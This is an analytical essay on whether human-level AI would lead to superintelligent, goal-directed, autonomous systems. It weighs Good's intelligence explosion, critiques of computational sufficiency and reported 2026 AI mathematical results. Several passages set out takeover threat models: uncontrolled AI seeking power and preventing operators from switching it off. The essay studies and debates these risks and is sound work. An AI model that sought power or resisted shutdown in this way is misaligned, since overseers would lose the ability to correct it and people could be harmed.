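# Whether human-level AI would lead to superintelligent, autonomous, goal-directed systems

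## The argument from human-level AI to dangerous superintelligence

Since the early decades of electronic computing, some mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have argued that machines with human-level intelligence would lead to machines far more intelligent than people, and that these could be dangerous if nobody controlled them. The best-known statement of this argument is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by the statistician I. J. Good, who imagined a machine that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, the machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed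 to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Some quotations of the passage stop just before that condition, including the one in *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), a philosophical analysis of the explosion. But the worry about control is as old as the idea itself. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, traces it to 1951, when Turing wrote that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) told an audience at IBM that the explosion could end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

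The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge accepted the explosion and rejected the docility. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, replied that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. That is a vivid comparison and a weak argument, since rabbits did not design us. Still, it marks the place where Good's passage needs the most filling in. (Good's dates were wrong, incidentally: 1978 was the guess in 1962, and by 1965 it was "more probable than not" before the century's end. The argument is conditional, so it survives the bad forecasts.)

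Good also started from a machine that already surpasses everyone. To get from a merely human-level machine to a catastrophe takes a longer chain:

1. Computation is enough. Running the right computation would produce human-level intelligence.
2. Human level is not a ceiling. The methods that reach it, or their successors, can go past it.
3. Software has technical advantages over brains, such as speed, exact copying and large memory.
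4. AI can speed up its own improvement, because AI research is itself intellectual work.
5. Systems this capable will be goal-directed.
6. They will act autonomously.
7. If nobody controls them, such systems would seek power, and could cause a catastrophe by doing so.

### What the terms mean

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), here means a system that performs at about the level of a typical person on most cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), uses the same threshold for AGI. Superintelligence, or ASI, means a system far better than humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beats every human at the board game Go, doesn't qualify because it can do nothing else. Chalmers suggested that the gap between superintelligence and humans should be at least as wide as the one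 between the most intelligent human and a mouse. *From AGI to ASI* requires a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology.

Real systems improve unevenly across tasks. Genewein and colleagues report that AI has already produced a proof about the equations of fluid flow (finite-time blowup for the forced Navier–Stokes problem) and translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. But they judge current models not yet general enough to count as human-level. By the time a system with such uneven abilities reaches the typical person's level on most tasks, it will be far above that level on many of them, so "human-level" describes its weaker abilities better than its stronger ones.

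Someone might object that intelligence is not a single quantity, so "more intelligent than us" has no clear meaning. Chalmers assumed a single measure for simplicity. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the arguments for catastrophic risk, think the danger depends on whether systems are very good at the tasks that help in gaining power, which doesn't require a single measure of intelligence.

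A system is goal-directed to the extent that steering towards certain outcomes, across varied circumstances, explains its behaviour. This doesn't require feelings. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) answered the complaint that machines lack pleasure and pain by pointing out that homing missiles behave as if they had motives. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, gives the example of Stockfish, the leading chess program, in *The Problem*. If an opponent blocks one of its plans, Stockfish switches to another plan for winning.

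Defining AI in terms of goals is not enough to establish step five, which requires a system that itself steers things toward a goal. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller 2020), for instance, counts as AI any artificial system whose complex behaviour is conducive to reaching goals, but those goals could be the user's. A route planner helps a driver reach an airport without steering anything itself.

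Autonomy is the degree to which a system chooses and carries out actions without a person approving them. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) treats it as one of four dimensions, along with how much the system can affect its surroundings, how complex its goals are and how many fields it can work in. The paper profiles ChatGPT-3.5 as a plain chat program and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with access to tools. A system's autonomy depends on both the model and what people connect it to, such as these tools.

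"Uncontrolled" is the most ambiguous of these words. A system is uncontrolled when the people who are supposed to direct it can no longer correct or stop it. It matters who has lost control and, as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) emphasises, at what level. A firm whose coding agent ignores an instruction has lost control of a task, but it still controls the agent if it can switch the agent off. A system can also be autonomous without being uncontrolled. An autopilot, for example, flies for hours without anyone approving its actions, but the pilot can take over at any moment.

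Four familiar things show how freely these properties come apart.

| | Ability | Goal-directedness | Autonomy | Control by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Far above human, at one game | Strong, inside the game | Picks its own moves once someone starts a game | Complete: anyone can close the program |
| Thermostat | Almost none | Faint: one temperature, one means of reaching it | High: it works day and night without approval | Complete: the householder turns the dial |
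| Question-answering model | Broad, and superhuman in places | Weak, or at least hard to establish | Low: it answers and people act | High: the operator can withdraw it |
| Corporation | Broader than any one employee's | Fairly strong: profit, by many means | High, though its parts are people | Partial: owners, courts, regulators |

High ability does not by definition include autonomy, and a system can be quite autonomous with almost no ability, as a thermostat is. The claim that superintelligent systems will have all of these properties together therefore needs an argument.

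One objection is that the argument seems to apply to corporations too, and they have not wiped out anyone's future. *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, a 2024 page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI's long-term effects, lists this objection as open. One reply is that a corporation runs on people, who think at human speed, cannot be copied and sometimes refuse instructions. If that reply is right, much of the danger depends on the technical advantages in step three, not on goals and autonomy alone.

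### Three readings of "implies"

When people ask whether human-level AI "implies" dangerous superintelligence, they may have any of three claims in mind.

People who say human-level AI would lead to superintelligence may mean that it follows logically. As a claim about human-level AI alone, this is false, because a war or a ban could, without contradiction, end all AI research the day after the first such system ran. Vinge comes closest to making this claim when he writes that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". But he supports it with a forecast about how firms and governments will compete, in which any law against a profitable advance just ensures that somebody else gets it first.

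Chalmers presented the step to superintelligence as a logically valid argument and qualified each premise with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, whether a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) analyses an even simpler argument about the danger: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. A valid argument can still have false premises, and Chalmers did not claim to have a knockdown argument for his. But anyone who rejects the conclusion of a valid argument must reject at least one premise. *AI Survival Stories* therefore classifies "survival stories", futures in which humanity lasts, by which premise fails.

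The second claim is that the outcome is likely unless someone prevents it. MIRI defends the strongest version, and its research leadership puts the chance of human extinction at upward of 90% if governments don't soon respond with aggressive policy. AI Impacts also sets out the argument as a claim about what happens by default, explicitly assuming that nobody makes a special effort to reduce the risk, but it is much less sure and calls the argument "suggestive but not watertight". Chalmers makes this kind of claim about superintelligence, though not about catastrophe. In a reply to critics, Chalmers (2012) restated the view that superintelligent systems will exist within centuries unless particular defeating conditions hold.

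Most academic defenders make only the third claim, that the outcome is a real possibility. Bales and colleagues advise readers to treat the arguments as trying to show that the outcome is plausible, not to prove it or even show that it is very probable. They cite the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at more than 10%. Genewein and colleagues, who write more about progress than danger, do not rule out that progress could keep accelerating beyond human level. Chalmers thought that even a small chance of an intelligence explosion would justify working out what forms it might take.

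These claims require different evidence. A single coherent counterexample refutes the first. The second requires probabilities and some view of what governments and companies will do. The third is the hardest to refute and therefore the least informative until someone attaches a number, since it covers both a one-in-ten chance and a one-in-a-million chance. Bales and colleagues count Thorstad, who wrote *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), among those who doubt that the risk is large enough to support even this modest claim. It is also a common mistake to repeat an argument that something terrible *could* happen as though it had shown that it would.

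### How the steps fit together

Steps two to four describe several routes to superintelligence. If human level is not a ceiling, human engineers may surpass it with larger models or new methods. If software has the advantages in step three, a human-level system could run very fast and in many copies, and the copies together might be superintelligent even if no single copy was. If AI speeds up AI research, each improvement could speed up the next. Genewein and colleagues describe four similar pathways (scaling, new paradigms, groups of agents and recursive improvement) and note that several could operate at once and compound. Refuting the intelligence explosion would therefore rule out only the route through recursive improvement.

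The routes to superintelligence share some obstacles. A true ceiling on the quality of machine thought would stop both human engineers and self-improving systems, leaving only gains in speed and numbers. Vinge doubted that those would amount to much by themselves, since a dog's mind run very fast for a thousand years might never arrive at a human insight. Genewein and colleagues also list limits on computing power, energy and money as possible obstacles that could slow scaling, groups of agents and recursive improvement.

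Steps five to seven work the other way, because the danger needs all of them. Write S for superintelligence, G for goal-directedness, A for autonomy and D for dangerous power-seeking. Then the chance of reaching the danger by this path is

P(S) × P(G given S) × P(A given S and G) × P(D given S, G and A).

Doubts about goals, autonomy and control weaken the conclusion far more than equal doubts about any one route to superintelligence, as some invented numbers illustrate. If each of the three routes independently has a 50% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%. If each of the last three steps has an 80% chance, the chance that all three hold is 0.8³, or about 51%, and the chance that the whole argument holds is about 45%. Halving the chance of one route lowers that total to about 42%, while halving the chance of step five lowers it to about 22%.

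The word "given" matters in that formula because steps five and six are likely to be true or false together. Customers who want a system that can finish a month-long project will also want it to stick to the objective and work unsupervised. Multiplying the probabilities of the two steps as if they were independent would make the danger look smaller than it is.

Step seven also combines two assumptions, that control fails and that the system's goals conflict with what people want. An uncontrolled machine with the aim Good recommended in 1959 might do no harm. AI Impacts makes the claim that the goals would be bad a separate premise. Popular versions of the argument are less careful. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people reason about AI risk, found 14 chains of reasoning, from 12 speakers, that include misaligned goals (goals the developers did not intend and would not want). It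 found another 6, from 4 speakers, that go directly from a large gap in intelligence to humans losing control and then to catastrophe. The shorter chain is incomplete, because a system that can outwit everyone still needs a goal that gives it a reason to do so.

AI could still be dangerous even if steps two to four fail. Bales and colleagues mention that AI systems could gain great power without being superintelligent. They could be very numerous, since copying software is cheap, or people could hand power to them because they are useful.

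## Whether computation is enough for human-level intelligence

The first step of the argument is computational sufficiency, the premise that running the right computation is enough to produce human-level intelligence. Critics have used mathematics, neuroscience and the philosophy of mind to argue against it, some of them long before there was much AI. The standard case for it is a pair of arguments that Chalmers set out in 2010. Neither depends on how good current AI systems are or describes how companies build them.

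### Two arguments that human-level AI is possible

The emulation argument starts from brain emulation, which Chalmers defines as simulating a brain's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce roughly the same patterns of behaviour.

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be human-level AI.

It follows that human-level AI will exist before long, unless something such as war or prohibition prevents it. A "machine" here is just a complex system whose parts interact according to laws, as the parts of a heart or a kidney do. The argument for premise 2 is that computers can in principle simulate physical processes to any desired accuracy, so as a last resort, someone could simulate a brain particle by particle. Premise 3 is nearly true by definition, since a system that behaves as people do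 in all areas performs at their level.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. Denying that the brain is a machine usually means accepting a strong form of dualism, in which a nonphysical mind acts on the brain. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness but sees little evidence for this stronger version, though he doesn't consider the question settled.

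By "before long", Chalmers meant within centuries, and his argument needs that much time. When the theorist Arkady Plotnitsky objected that the brain might be too complex to emulate in time, Chalmers allowed one century for simulating individual cells and their connections, another for any structure that left out, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates". They are good enough for an argument about what is possible, but not for predicting the next ten years.

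The evolutionary argument is shorter:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, people can produce it too, before long.

Engineers should be able to produce human-level intelligence faster than evolution did, because they have some foresight and intelligence to start with, and evolution had neither.

The evolutionary argument is weaker because evolution may have been extraordinarily lucky. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that we can't dismiss this possibility the way we normally dismiss explanations that rely on luck. Even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion, everyone who wondered about it would live on one of those planets, so our existence tells us little about how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. Octopuses are some evidence that it wasn't very hard, since they evolved their intelligence separately from ours and we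 could have existed without them. But they are evidence only about octopus-level intelligence, and the hard part might come later. Chalmers ended up giving the evolutionary argument a secondary role and resting the case on emulation.

### Why behaviour is enough

The philosopher John Searle accepted that a computer might behave exactly like a person, but denied that this would give it a mind. In his 1980 Chinese room thought experiment, someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room, looks up incoming Chinese symbols in a rulebook and passes out the symbols it prescribes. Chinese speakers outside think the answers come from a fluent speaker. The person is running a program but does not understand the Chinese, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

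Ned Block (1981) imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to some length and simply looks up the next line. It would pass any conversational test of that length without doing anything we would call thinking. (Nobody could build it, because there are far more possible hour-long conversations than atoms in the observable universe. An emulated brain is also a different kind of thing, since it goes through the brain's own steps to reach an answer.)

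Chalmers thinks these objections fail, and that a system with the same internal computational structure as a brain would have the same mental life. But his argument for superintelligence doesn't depend on this. He stipulates that intelligence is measured wholly by a system's behaviour, meaning its physical outputs, and its dispositions to behave. Searle and Block could therefore both be right about understanding without defeating the argument, since Searle's Chinese room would still answer questions in Chinese.

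The danger argument can accept the same stipulation, because its later steps also concern what systems do, such as whether they improve the next generation of AI, find another route when somebody blocks their plans, or prevent their operators from switching them off. A pathogen is equally dangerous whether or not the program that designed it understands biology. If understanding affects how well a system does these things, the effect will show up in its behaviour, and if it has no effect, the danger is the same without it. Certainty that machines understand nothing is therefore not, by itself, a reason to feel safe. The stipulation does leave out the serious questions of whether an AI could suffer and whether a future full of unconscious machines would be worth anything.

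Searle and Block both granted that a machine could behave intelligently, so nothing AI did in 2026 counts against their arguments. Even an AI that proved every open conjecture in mathematics would not affect Searle's argument.

In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, a newer paper of this kind from Google DeepMind, Lerchner (2026) argues that computation cannot produce consciousness because computation already depends on a conscious being. On the standard account, a physical system computes something when a mapping takes its physical states to abstract states so that the physical changes mirror the logical ones. A circuit that passes through a fixed series of voltages could represent a melody, the same melody backwards, or a run of stock prices, and nothing in the voltages favours any of these. Lerchner argues that an experiencing "mapmaker" therefore has to decide which voltages count as which symbols,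 and that simulating a process is different from having it, just as a graphics chip that simulates photosynthesis makes no glucose. *From Maps to Metabolism*, a November 2026 paper, traces much of this argument to earlier writers, including Searle.

The argument's weak point is its comparison with photosynthesis. Simulated glucose can't feed anyone, but a simulated calculation gives the real answer, and a simulated plan is a plan that somebody can carry out. Consciousness might be more like glucose, but the abilities that matter to the danger argument are more like calculation. Lerchner, who expects "highly capable" AGI and describes it as a non-sentient tool, seems to agree about the abilities. But a lack of sentience doesn't establish that AGI would remain a tool.

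### Gödel's theorem and non-computable physics

Other critics deny that a computer could even match human behaviour. Their most famous argument uses a theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms with fixed rules for deriving theorems from them. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for simple arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved, roughly "this formula is unprovable in the system".

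In 1961, the philosopher J. R. Lucas used Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue against machine intelligence. He held that every machine is a concrete instance of a formal system, so for every machine there is a formula that it cannot prove but that we can see to be true. He concluded that no machine is the equal of a human mind. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes this passage from Lucas in order to argue against it.

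The weak point is the phrase "we can see to be true". Call the system F and its unprovable formula G. Gödel's reasoning shows that *if* F is consistent, G is true, and F can also prove that conditional. To conclude that G is true, a person would have to know that F is consistent, and nobody could be confident of that for an F complicated enough to reproduce a whole human mind.

The physicist Roger Penrose tried to close this gap in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Suppose a mathematician says "I am F", meaning that F contains every method of proof that humans can use. The mathematician trusts those methods, and so concludes that F is sound and that it remains sound when the statement "I am F" is added. But this larger system has its own unprovable formula, which the mathematician can now see is true. The mathematician has therefore gone beyond F, so F does not contain every human method of proof.

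This argument is ingenious, but it requires mathematicians to know for certain that their methods never lead them to a falsehood. Real mathematicians make mistakes and correct them later. A machine that worked in the same fallible way would escape the argument, because the theorem covers only consistent systems. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026), which applies Gödel's result to language models, concedes that humans face the same limit if one models their reasoning as a finite formal system. Lucas would reject that assumption, but he needs evidence against it other than the theorem.

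Chalmers has a quicker reply to Penrose. Even if the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, as Penrose holds, it is still a physical system, and engineers may be able to exploit the same processes. Chalmers gives a similar reply to the logician Selmer Bringsjord, who argued that an ordinary computer could never create a system of a higher computational class. An AI that could handle physical materials might assemble one, even though its own program stayed within the lower class. Greater intelligence also may not require a higher class, since mice, apes and Einstein may all belong to the same one.

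This reply allows for human-level AI but gives up the claim that computation is enough for it. Such an AI might lack the advantages software has over brains, since those depend on minds being software. Physics forbids making an exact copy of an unknown quantum state, so a mind that depended on such states might be impossible to duplicate. Someone who agrees with Penrose should still expect human-level AI to be possible, but has less reason to expect a million copies of it.

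AI's mathematical work in 2026 doesn't refute Lucas. Genewein and colleagues mention a single batch of hundreds of AI-generated manuscripts, many formalised in the proof checker Lean, and a proof in Lean stays inside a formal system. But nearly everything that human mathematicians publish also stays inside a formal system, so even if Lucas were right, humans would hardly ever use the ability that he says machines lack.

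### Skill and complexity

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who began criticising AI in the 1960s, argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that human skill does not consist of following rules. An experienced driver responds to the whole situation on the road. If you try to write that skill down as rules, each rule needs further rules about when it applies, and those need rules too.

Dreyfus was largely right about the programs of the time, which followed rules that programmers had written by hand. Chalmers replies that Dreyfus left open the possibility of other mechanical systems, such as networks of simple connected units. Present AI systems are networks of this kind. Nobody wrote the rules by which a language model finishes a sentence, yet the model runs on an ordinary digital computer. So the objection applies to programming with hand-written rules, not to computation in general.

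The results of 2026 are relevant to Dreyfus's views because AI has now translated a large working program into another programming language, which takes a good deal of unwritten know-how. His views about the body are harder to test this way, since a person learns a lot by having hands and moving among other people. Chalmers replies to critics who stress embodiment and culture that engineers can supply both, either with a robot or by simulating the surroundings along with the brain, which takes more computing.

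Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith made a more technical case in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They argue that human intelligence is a capacity of a complex system that constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings and changes its own structure as it runs. Mathematics gives good predictive models of simple systems, such as planets in orbit, but not of systems like this. In their view, statistical learning doesn't help because the system keeps changing, so samples of its past behaviour don't represent what it will do next. If they are right, nobody will ever have a model of the mind that a computer could run.

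Emulating a brain doesn't require predicting in detail what a given person will say next Tuesday. Landgrebe and Smith are probably right that nobody will do that, but an emulated brain only has to behave the way people generally do, and people manage this without predicting one another. Similarly, forecasters can't predict the weather a month ahead, but their models still generate realistic weather for that day. An AI that reaches human level by some other route doesn't need a model of the brain at all. Landgrebe and Smith also predicted that machines would not master human language, and by any behavioural standard that forecast now looks wrong.

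### The proof that learning is intractable

A critic can also accept that thinking is computation and deny that anyone could find the right program. This is the position of van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, who offered a mathematical proof of it. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can use any machine-learning method, present or future, and has perfect data. The data are pairs, each consisting of a situation *s* and something that a human might do in it, drawn from a distribution D. Her task is to find a program, within some limit on length, that runs an algorithm A for which

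Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the subset that a human might show in situation *s*, and *n* is the length of the situation's description. The fraction is the success rate of blind guessing. Dr. Ingenia only has to beat that rate by the margin ε(n), which can be tiny as long as it doesn't shrink faster than 1/n^d for some fixed *d*, and she need only succeed with a similarly modest probability.

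The proof works by reduction. It shows that a fast method for this task would also give a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that Shuichi Hirahara proved intractable in 2022. The problem is to tell, from sample inputs with yes-or-no labels, whether some short, efficient program predicts the labels perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true.

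Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Somebody could run it several times on the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, test each resulting program on fresh samples and keep the best. If the best one beat chance, the answer would be "perfect", and otherwise "chance". That would solve an intractable problem quickly, so the fast learning method cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the near future is at best a "decoy", and that claims that AGI is inevitable are false.

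Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof mistakenly changes what D stands for. D begins as the distribution of human behaviour and becomes any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently. Human behaviour has a lot of structure; people's chess moves, for example, obey the rules of chess. A method might therefore learn human behaviour very well but fail on the peculiar distributions that Perfect-vs-Chance can contain, in which case the reduction doesn't hold.

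Guerzhoy also shows that the argument proves too much, because every line of the proof still holds if "human-like behaviour" is replaced with "recognising the photographs in ImageNet", a standard test collection. The proof would then imply that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable, but neural networks learned to do it in 2012. It would also imply that learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones is intractable. A blog essay, *Counting Arguments and AI*, argues informally that the problems people want solved resemble one another and are nothing like random draws from all possible problems.

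The proof might be repaired by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones such as encryption that hide their own workings, so that human behaviour contains unlearnable parts. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads. If they use pen and paper, the intermediate steps can be included in the data, which makes learning easier. He does not claim that human behaviour is tractable to learn, and nobody has proved that it is. Children do learn it from a few years of experience, but they start with helpful inductive biases, or built-in leanings towards some patterns over others. Whether engineers can find biases that work as well is an empirical question.

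The record of AI is substantial evidence on that question. Language models predict what people write far better than chance, which is the kind of success the formula requires. Van Rooij and colleagues expect the likeness to break down under rigorous testing. They could add that intractability concerns how the resources required grow as situations become more complex, so no single success refutes it. That is true, but for the same reason their theorem doesn't rule out any particular machine. The danger argument also doesn't require a human-like system, since one that made inhuman mistakes in social situations but did excellent chemistry would be enough.

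### Whether computation can produce new concepts

Lerchner also makes a claim about ability. On his account, a concept such as *red* is a common core that an agent extracts from its experiences of red things. He argues that an algorithm that groups similar data has no such experiences, so it finds only a compressed address for the data and not a concept. Genewein and colleagues, including Lerchner, draw on this for a hypothesis they call the abstraction barrier, which holds that systems trained mainly on human writing can recombine human concepts but cannot form new ones. They imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, all of it from before Newton. It seems very unlikely that this model would arrive at general relativity.

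Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, reaches a similar conclusion without appealing to experience. Zahavy argues that generative AI is good at finding patterns and increasingly good at formal proof, but has no mechanism for inventing an explanation when data are scarce, as Einstein did. This is a limitation of one kind of system that a better program might overcome, whereas on Lerchner's view no program could.

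The thought experiment is weaker evidence than it seems, because no single scholar of 1650 would have arrived at general relativity either, however many books they had read. Developing the theory took many people more than two centuries, and they ran experiments, so the fair comparison is with a large group of AI systems that can also run experiments. Genewein and colleagues themselves suggest that learning through interaction might overcome the barrier. When we judge intelligence by behaviour, a machine only has to be able to use its categories to predict and invent things, whether or not they are real concepts. Lerchner's argument about mapmakers gives no reason why a machine couldn't do this.

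Proofs of open conjectures are only partial evidence here, because people had already framed the questions and supplied most of the concepts. If an AI introduced a new scientific concept that researchers then couldn't do without, that would be much better evidence. But most people don't invent concepts in physics, so an inability to invent them would limit how far AI could go beyond human level more than whether it could get there.

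### How much computation a brain is worth

Even if some computation would be enough for human-level intelligence, there may not be enough computing power to run it. For example, simulating a brain particle by particle might work in principle, but no computer anyone could build would be able to run the simulation. The useful figure is the computing power needed to do what the brain does at the coarsest level of detail that still works.

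Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives the best-known estimate. Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second are enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10²¹ operations per second are needed at under 10%.

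One of his methods starts from the number of signals that cross the brain's synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. There are between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ of these crossings a second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each one, the total is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. Most of the disagreement is about the number of operations per crossing. If chemistry inside the cell does much of the brain's computing, 100 may be far too few.

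Nvidia's H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second. One chip therefore matches Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's raw computing power, though it draws about 700 watts compared with the brain's 20. Reaching 10¹⁷ operations per second takes a hundred chips, and reaching 10²¹ takes a million, which only the largest companies could assemble. These comparisons somewhat overstate the chips' usable computing power because, as Genewein and colleagues note, moving data between memory and processors, or from chip to chip, can take up much of the time.

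Carlsmith's figure also covers only the computation needed to run a mind, and finding the right software takes more. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in its first thirty years. Outside estimates suggest that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took roughly twenty times as many, and GPT-4 was not a human-level system. Either the brain does much more computing than Carlsmith's central figure allows, or it uses its computation better, perhaps because evolution had already done part of the training. Chalmers took a view of the second kind in 2010, when he wrote that the biggest bottleneck was software and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

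## Whether human level is a stopping point

Step two of the argument is that if engineers find the right software, they or their successors could then go past human level. Some critics doubt this because they think people with good tools are already close to the best any system could manage. To weigh this objection, we need to know where "human level" is, and the definitions in use put it in quite different places.

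### Where human level is

Genewein and colleagues equate their bar for AGI, the median person, with "Competent AGI" in *Levels of AGI* (2024) by Morris and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind. *Levels of AGI* grades systems by percentile. An emerging system does about as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better, a competent one reaches the median of skilled adults, an expert one reaches the 90th percentile, and a virtuoso reaches the 99th. A superhuman system outperforms everyone.

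The two bars differ because Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. They would judge its English prose against that of people who are fluent and literate in English. The median person cannot translate Finnish, so AI surpassed the median person at this years ago, but matching the median Finnish translator is much harder. People who disagree about whether AI has reached human level may just be comparing it with different people.

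Human level also rises as tools improve, since a person with a computer can do things that the same person could not have done in 1900. Genewein and colleagues point out that if any tool is allowed, people could reach any level by building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer. They therefore measure AGI against what individual people can do today. Chalmers also used current human standards as the baseline, and counted people with brain implants as artificial systems.

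A different approach leaves humans out altogether. The Legg-Hutter score, which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007, measures an agent's average performance across all computable tasks:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every computable task μ.

Here π is the agent, V(π, μ) is its expected total reward in task μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the task. Simpler tasks have more weight, so a task whose program is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, updates their probabilities as it observes more, and plans accordingly.

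This scale has a maximum, and the human level has no special place on it. But nobody can compute the score for a person or a machine, so the scale doesn't show how far below the maximum humans are. It also gives most of its weight to very simple worlds that nobody cares about. It is useful here mainly for making clear that "as intelligent as a person" and "as intelligent as possible" are separate ideas, and that anyone who thinks they coincide needs an argument.

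### What AI could do in late 2026

The clearest cases of AI above human level come from mathematics. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 an employee asked an unreleased version of its model Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Claude did not solve it, but it proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros of a certain function lie where Riemann thought they all do, up from 41.6%. Anthropic did not expect the techniques Claude used to lead to a full proof.

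Three months later, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a full proof he had found with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, which Williams thinks is probably more than humans have ever written (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Several independent proof checkers accepted it within a day (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). However, this was joint work, in which Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting and, by his account, Claude made a crucial suggestion late on (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026).

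Humans had a smaller part in the next result. On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the famous P ≠ NP conjecture. The proofs concern the permanent, a quantity that has the same formula as the determinant of a matrix but with all the minus signs changed to plus. Computers can calculate determinants quickly. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that Anthropic's proof requires any circuit of additions and multiplications for the permanent of an n×n matrix to have a size of at least

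exp(c · (log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c > 0.

Any polynomial n^k equals exp(k · log n), so this lower bound eventually outgrows every polynomial. OpenAI's proof gives a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. *两大AI公司同日公布"VP≠VNP"问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that Claude found Anthropic's proof, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean. It also relays the opinion of Tom Gur, a Cambridge researcher, that the advance went far beyond mathematicians' existing techniques.

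In December, an internal Claude model settled the invariant subspace problem. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, a kind of space with lengths and angles, must map some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. Claude constructed an operator that doesn't. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an independent rebuild of the Lean proof, which passed three separate checkers.

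METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress in software by the length of the tasks a model has an even chance of completing, judged by how long they take a skilled person. AI agents now often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Models do badly at some tasks that look easier. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and measured how often they chose the one experienced researchers had preferred. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human experts. Random guessing would score at least 60% about one time in 25.

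TASTE measures agreement with experts, not how the research turned out, so a model with better judgement than the experts would lose marks when it correctly disagreed with them.

Having good research ideas may be a separate ability from judging other people's. In November 2026, Khanna, Putterman and Song posted the first deterministic linear-time algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the points of a network. This solved a problem that had been open for decades. Aaronson reports that they credit the model GPT-6.2 Astra with the main ideas. Baig and colleagues did not test that model, so the comparison is only suggestive.

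AI's abilities are uneven even within mathematics. OpenAI's models proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to optimisation problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, called the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help" in text messages quoted in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). Aaronson adds that when OpenAI released the proof with 371 other results, people had understood almost none of them.

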